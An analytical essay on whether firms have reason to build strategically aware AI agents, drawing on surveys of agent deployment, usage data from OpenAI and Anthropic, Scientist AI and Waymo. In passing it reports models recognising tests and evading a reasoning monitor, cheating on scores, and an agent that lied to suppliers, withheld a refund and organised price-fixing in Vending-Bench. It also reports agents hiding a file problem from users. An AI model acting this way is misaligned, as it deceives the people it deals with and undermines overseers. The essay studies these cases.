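Performance on METR's tasks shows little about strategic awareness. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: no task involves dealing with other autonomous agents, few involve a scarce resource, and very few penalise mistakes. An agent could score very highly without knowing anything about rivals, customers or the people who control its permissions.

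Researchers have mostly tested whether a model can tell that it is being tested, which is a narrower form of awareness. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 records of AI use from 61 collections, some from tests and some from real users. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

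The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Zvi concludes that future versions will always know when they are being tested, but OpenAI's comparison of two models does not establish this.

Recognising a test is only a small part of strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating comes somewhat closer, because a model that cheats exploits the way a task awards success. But the cheating was aimed at a score, and it is little evidence that the model makes plans about power over people. Models also misjudge their situation, as the Claude models did in 2026 when they discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

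### Taking one subject out of the training data

A developer could try to keep this knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. The best experiments on this concern weapons. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text about biology that could help someone build a biological weapon. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. They were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models treated with earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

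Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025, filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over chance by about a third, with no significant loss in mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

These results show that a developer can easily remove a small subject with fairly clear boundaries. Strategic awareness is harder to separate out because facts about who controls money, how managers make decisions, what competitors do and how computer permissions work are spread through business news, novels, court cases and software manuals. A model trained without them would be bad at clerical work as well as strategy.

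*Deep Ignorance* also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it alongside the question, for example through a search tool. The clinic's income agent reads the owner's email every day, so it would soon learn who can change its permissions even if its training data had contained nothing about office politics.

Drexler proposes keeping a model's broad knowledge but giving it a narrow job, as with his translator that knows history and chemistry but only translates. This adds almost nothing to the developer's costs, because the limits come from the product around the model. The small helpers in Gu and Lin's coding system already work this way. But a clinic using such a model can widen its job at any time, because the model already knows enough to do more.

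### A scientist without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose something more ambitious in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and the pursuit of goals, and want to build a system that has only the first. They call it Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain what people have observed, and the other answers questions by consulting all the theories in proportion to how probable they are:

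P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, if the theory is true)

Suppose an insurer has begun to refuse more of a clinic's requests, and the clinic asks Scientist AI whether correcting its billing codes would solve the problem. In this invented example, the system gives a 70% chance that the insurer has tightened its rules and a 30% chance that the codes are faulty. Correcting the codes would succeed 10% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so the answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%. A chatbot trained to please its users might give a confident yes. Scientist AI would be rewarded only for accurate probabilities, so its training would give it no reason to favour one future over another.

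The proposal also includes using Scientist AI alongside agents. Before an agent acts, the system could estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million in donations to develop the idea, and planned to start from openly available models. Companies that already use agents might pay for such a system because it could replace some of the people who check the agents' work.

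A predictor that only answers questions can be made part of a system that plans and acts by putting it in a loop. A short program asks it which available action would make a goal most likely, carries out that action, reports the result and asks again. Programmers did this with GPT-3 within weeks of its release in 2020, connecting it to a computer's command line.

The routine METR uses to test models shows how little work it now takes to turn a model into an agent. For each new model, METR's staff choose among existing programs that supply the tools and the loop, and adjust one on a small set of practice tasks. When METR moved five models from one testing system to another, three performed about equally well on both, and the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56 minutes to 59.

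But putting a predictor in a loop does not always produce a good agent. METR wrapped GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, in the same sort of program and measured a time horizon of less than four minutes. Checking every possible plan is also impractical, since ten possible actions at each of six steps make a million plans. A much better predictor could instead estimate how likely each next action is to lead to success if competent choices follow it, which would need only ten questions per step.

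So the objection gets stronger as Scientist AI gets better at its intended job. Even if Bengio and colleagues succeeded completely, a short program would be enough to make their system plan. Their design could still prevent a model from pursuing goals when nobody has put it in a loop. Customers who want an agent would have to build one on purpose, but few firms would find that difficult.

### Does strategic awareness earn money?

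If strategic awareness were profitable by itself, developers would have a reason to cultivate it even if they could leave it out. The best-known test is Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, negotiates, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or try to trick it. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

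Opus 4.6 made some of its money by exploiting what the other parties knew and wanted. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to send. In a version with competing machines, it organised a price-fixing agreement among them. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

Strategic awareness appears to raise earnings here, but the test cannot separate its effect from that of other improvements in the models. A model that keeps accurate records over thousands of steps and never forgets to restock will also earn more. The simulation also overstates how profitable deceit is. Cheated customers cannot sue or warn others, and no regulator investigates the price-fixing, so the business is liable for almost none of the harm it causes.

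The result was different in a small real shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run in Anthropic's office in 2025. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. The second did much better, and Anthropic credited much of the improvement to better tools and compulsory procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. These changes helped more than adding a second AI as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. The chief executive approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them.

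A good model of the other side should also help in negotiation. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Such strategic knowledge is useful, but people put much of it into the instructions. A firm could give the same advice to an agent that negotiates over one product and has no information about the rest of the business.

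### Who still makes the big decisions

Drexler predicted that leaders would keep strategic decisions and leave fast, tactical ones to machines. OpenAI's researchers are a hard test of this prediction, because few people have better agents or more reason to use them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, says that staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Safety and post-training staff credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining staff had developed ideas together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

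The researchers also thought they were better than the models at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and writing. Other tests support this view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks taken from Epoch's work.

Earlier in 2026, METR compared agents with people in an open-ended contest to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors spent about 16 hours, worth about $2,500, on each 1% of improvement, and most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and looked for the budget below which an agent got more improvement for the money and above which a person did. That budget was between $0 and $3,300. The two best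 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, have since had several successors.

Drexler's forecast that leaders would keep making choices themselves has held up at OpenAI, but perhaps for a reason that will not last. He expected leaders to do this because they would lose little by it and because they like having authority. People at OpenAI do it because they still choose better than AI does. One pretraining researcher agreed, but was not at all confident that this would remain true for long.

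Meanwhile, the agents have taken over many smaller decisions. By October they were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from half a day earlier in the year. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Someone running 16 agents can decide what each works on, but has to let them choose when to abandon an approach and which result to follow up.

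## What firms and users chose in 2025 and 2026

Few organisations work the way OpenAI's researchers do. From April to November 2025, Pan and colleagues, whose interviews were the source of the clinic's approvals workflow, studied AI systems that already had real users. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on 86 systems that were in full use or on trial.

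Most of these systems had little freedom. In 68% of them, the AI took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the steps in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, in a sealed-off environment where automatic tests checked the work before it reached the real system.

Seventeen of the same 20 teams used closed models, often the best that Anthropic or OpenAI then sold, and 14 used them without further training. The teams told interviewers that running costs hardly mattered next to the wages of the medical staff and senior engineers whose time the systems saved. One of the exceptions had so much work that renting a model would have cost too much, so it tuned an open model and ran it on chips the company already owned. This is the kind of case in which the break-even formula favours a specialised system.

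Among builders who had compared their agent with ordinary software or with people doing the job, 83% preferred the agent.

### One survey, two readings

Much of this evidence supports Drexler's AI services view. The firms wanted bounded jobs done, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the firms deliberately gave up capability to keep control. Experimental systems in the survey ran for more steps than systems in use, so teams seem to have given systems less freedom as products neared release. Pan and colleagues think human checks may remain a deliberate part of the design even after models improve.

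Someone who agrees with Gwern Branwen would look instead at why the builders used agents. Their most common reasons were higher productivity (80%) and fewer hours of human work (72%), and Branwen expects those pressures to push people out. The builders also saw unreliability as the main obstacle. 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top difficulty, far more than chose any other category. That obstacle should shrink as models get better. Carlsmith, who counts whatever is cheapest to build with as part of the incentive, could add that the approvals workflow doesn't require its model to plan, yet the money still goes to a developer that trains models to plan.

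The 83% is weak evidence for either side. Most of these "agents" are workflows by Anthropic's distinction, so the builders who preferred them mostly preferred AI to older software or human labour. Their preference doesn't show whether they wanted the AI to choose its own steps. The figure may also rest on very few people. Only 39% of builders had compared their agent with anything else. A related question about evaluation drew 31 answers, and if about as many people answered this one, about 12 had made a comparison and ten of them preferred the agent.

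The sample also leans towards success, because a team that tried an agent and went back to ordinary software would not appear among the 86 systems. Pan and colleagues found many of their respondents through agent conferences, an online course on agents and professional contacts, and only 60 people answered the question about steps. They present the results as evidence of how teams approach the work, and warn against treating the percentages as fixed. The models have also changed since the interviews, in which the best ones were Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

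### Who took up Codex

OpenAI's agent Codex began in April 2025 as a programming tool and now does other office work as well. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. They sorted people's requests with automatic classifiers, without researchers reading them. OpenAI sells Codex, and all six authors worked for the company, two of them as contractors.

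They compared people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an employer, and OpenAI's own staff. The first two rows of the table cover everyone who used either Codex or ChatGPT, and the last two cover only Codex users in one week of June.

| | Personal accounts | Employer accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of all text produced | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
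| Never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used a saved set of instructions | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Most of OpenAI's customers were still using a chatbot in June, but its agent, Codex, already produced most of the text in employers' accounts because a minority of users used it heavily. The average engineer with an employer account got 27% of their AI text from Codex, but Codex produced 88% of all the AI text these engineers generated.

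People also gave Codex bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Among people with personal accounts, the share who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

This is the best evidence that delegation grew, but the measure exaggerates the growth if people also sent more requests. If a constant 1% of requests are for eight-hour jobs, about 10% of people who send ten requests a month will send at least one such request, compared with about 26% of people who send thirty. The sample was also small, one in a thousand personal accounts, and included only people who let OpenAI train on their data. A request for eight hours of work may well fail, too. As late as October, OpenAI's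 own research agents completed only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours.

Outside OpenAI, the spread of Codex beyond software was limited. The number of users who were not developers grew faster than the number who were, but from a much lower base. Software work still took up the largest share of requests in every group, and the average person in a legal job with an employer account produced 1.9% of their AI text through Codex.

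Legal and recruiting staff at OpenAI hardly used Codex in January. By early April it produced about 20% of the text they generated with AI, and a month later about 75%. Johnston and colleagues suggest that this shows what happens when there are few obstacles to adoption. The rise also reflects conditions at OpenAI, which builds the product, gives staff unlimited use of it and runs training sessions to encourage them. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not a typical workplace.

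The last row of the table covers skills, OpenAI's name for saved instructions that tell an agent how to do one type of task, such as a monthly report in the house style. Skills can include scripts and links to other software. Between 1 March and 11 June, the share of weekly Codex users who used one rose from 5.4% to 26.6%. So while people were handing over more work, they were also writing down more of how to do it. This matters for the choice between agents and workflows because a firm with good skills gets some of the predictability of a fixed workflow and keeps an agent that can deal with exceptions. Similarly, Claude's second attempt at running Anthropic's office shop went better because it had to follow set procedures.

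### How long agents work before someone steps in

Most stretches of unsupervised work by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are very short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the time between a person's instruction and the moment Claude stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly as the number of users doubled.

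Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Its better argument is that the longest stretches of autonomous work lengthened smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out, which suggests that users were slowly learning to trust the agent. Its weaker argument compares the longest stretches, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours. But an agent might finish such a task in 40 minutes, so the difference between the figures doesn't by itself show unused autonomy. Anthropic accepts that the two are not directly comparable.

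New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for problems. Some of the difference arises because Claude Code asks for approval by default, and people change the setting once they know where it is. The experienced group also tends to exclude people who disliked the agent.

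Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex work. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked for clarification of a vague request, and in only 11% it asked for approval. A more reliable model would need approval less often, but it would still have to find out which approach the customer prefers, as Liang's account of novel decisions predicts.

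Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, or about 16 when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

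Most of the systems Pan and colleagues studied took no more than ten actions. The number of steps reveals little, because a coding agent chooses its ten actions and an approvals workflow does not.

The division of decisions fits Drexler's expectation that people would keep strategy and hand over tactics, at least while a person is in the session. But Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a person, which it calls a substantial share of activity, and Claude is most likely to do the planning in those sessions. Anthropic also relied on Claude itself to read the transcripts and judge who had decided what.

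When Claude rated a user as an expert in the task, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices, and experts succeeded more often. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without being able to program. This makes sense if much of the effort of using an agent goes into telling it what to do. A clinic whose billing manager can describe the job precisely has more reason to buy an agent than a clinic where nobody can.

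### When agents wait for people

Anthropic's own staff have gone much further than its customers in using agents. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that, in the company's study of its workforce, agents' combined working hours overtook employees' in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. The share of interactive sessions that people spent managing other agents rose from 10% to 22%. Even someone in a non-technical job would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

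Agents that work this much spend a lot of time waiting. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Inc. Russia gives the figure as 80% of all session time, a much stronger claim, and I would rely on the weaker one. Either way, Anthropic has reached the limit in Branwen's formula.

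One response is to let software do the checking. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. People could not check everything that many agents do, so software screens every action before the agent carries it out. It screened more than a billion actions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures how many harmful actions got through, or how many of the blocked ones were harmless.

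By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, though no part of the work ran fully without people. In November the company published *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act. The guide shows that a seller expects customers to want such agents, but it is not yet evidence that customers are buying them.

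### What supervision looks like

Outside the AI companies, people supervise agents in a rougher way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents at work. The developers did much of their supervising before the agent wrote anything, by restricting what it could touch and working out a plan with it. They then watched some of the work as it happened and reviewed the result.

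They aimed for efficient supervision and accepted that it would be imperfect. Many found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests saves time, but tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. When supervision takes less time, part of the reason may be that people are checking less. The chain model assumes that the checker notices every failure, but a developer who reads only the test results will miss some.

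Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers looked for heavy users in well-resourced companies, and less experienced users probably have a harder time.

Banks and their suppliers have to keep records that an auditor can follow, so their use of agents may show limits that come from rules. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zafin, a company that makes software for banks, used its own agent platform to add features to two of its products. The order of the stages is fixed, and people can review the work when it arrives, when the agent has planned it and when it is done. Within a stage, the agent chooses its own approach. If something is ambiguous, the agent asks about it, and the job waits for an answer.

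| | Pricing software | Deal negotiation software | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for new features | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Average interventions per request | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Average rounds of work per request | 6.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Estimated effort saved | 38% | 76% | 53% |

People stepped in to steer, correct or clarify an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two. The negotiation software needed more rounds of work but fewer interventions, and it saved more effort. We would expect this if extra rounds add little burden as long as the machine does them alone.

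The savings are all estimates by Zafin's developers, who judged how long each request would have taken without the platform. Their team leaders agreed the figures, and Zafin sells the platform. Daya and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code or how easy it will be to maintain. They also did not compare the platform with an agent free to choose its own stages, so the fixed order may have helped, or may only have served to satisfy an auditor.

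Zafin bought agents and put them inside a workflow with fixed stages, but let the AI choose its own method within each stage. The arrangement combines the two approaches that this debate usually sets against each other, so it isn't a clear win for either.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo's cars have far more autonomy than any system in Pan and colleagues' survey, but far less general ability than the models inside those systems. The cars plan and act without anyone approving each turn, and driving does not require strategic awareness.

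Passengers were taking more than half a million Waymo robotaxi rides a week in mid-November, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company did the analysis itself, but over that many miles the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

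On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

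The freeway failures happened where driving depends on understanding people. A human driver who has never seen police cars spread across the lanes still knows that somebody wants the traffic to stop. This could be an argument for building a car with a broader model of the world, but Drexler would expect a simpler fix, because Waymo need only teach its fleet about police roadblocks once. Even a car with the broader model would only need to understand what officers on the road want, which is far from planning around who holds power.

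The taxis are therefore a counterexample to a step that Carlsmith's argument needs. People will pay a lot for a machine that plans and acts alone, but in this market that demand has not led to strategic awareness. Driving may be unusual, because although the car's surroundings are complicated, its goal is simply to reach an address, and the ride is over in minutes. The clinic's income agent has a more complicated goal and a longer task.

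### Why firms allow so little freedom

Firms may give agents little autonomy because the agents still make too many mistakes, because the work suits a fixed sequence of steps anyway, or because rules require it. Better models would have a different effect in each case.

If people check agents often because agents make mistakes, each generation of models should work much longer between checks. The teams in Pan and colleagues' survey gave this reason, and there was good cause to distrust the agents of 2025. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* describes agents that could not read the file they had been given and found a different one, which hid the problem from the person who would use the result. The growth in day-long requests to Codex fits this explanation well. The median stretch of work in Claude Code fits it less well, because it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, though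 an influx of beginners could hide an increase among everyone else.

If the work suits workflows, better models should lower costs more than they change how systems are designed. A clinic would put a cheaper model into the same approvals sequence and keep the saving. Agents would get more freedom in irregular work such as fixing bugs, while the share of routine work that runs in a fixed order would stay about the same. The Wharton and Accenture estimate that few tasks need a frontier model supports this view, as do the savings from chaining, which do not depend on an agent. Pan and colleagues also found teams that kept an old model running because a newer one broke the instructions they had built around it, and such teams will not rush to replace a sequence that works.

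If rules are the reason agents' freedom is limited, that freedom should stay level while models improve, then change suddenly when a regulator or court acts. It should also differ between places where firms use the same system. Waymo's cars showed this difference in November, when the same cars could drive themselves on a city street but not on a freeway. For office work, evidence from 2025 suggests that rules are not the reason. Only 3% of builders ranked governance as their hardest problem, and 17% ranked compliance and user trust first. But the survey covered only builders with a system in use or on trial, so it missed any firm that had given up because of its lawyers or the risk of liability.

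I think mistakes were the main limit on agents in 2025 and still are in most firms, but they are less and less of a limit in coding, where agents now spend much of their time waiting for people. Routine office work is harder to judge because the survey that found 16 of 20 teams using fixed workflows is a year old.

Zafin could help distinguish between the explanations by running another 49 requests with newer models. If its people intervened because the agents got things wrong, the average of 2.9 should fall quickly, and the company would probably remove stages that no longer catch mistakes. If the stages exist for the auditor, the company will keep them even after the agents stop making mistakes.
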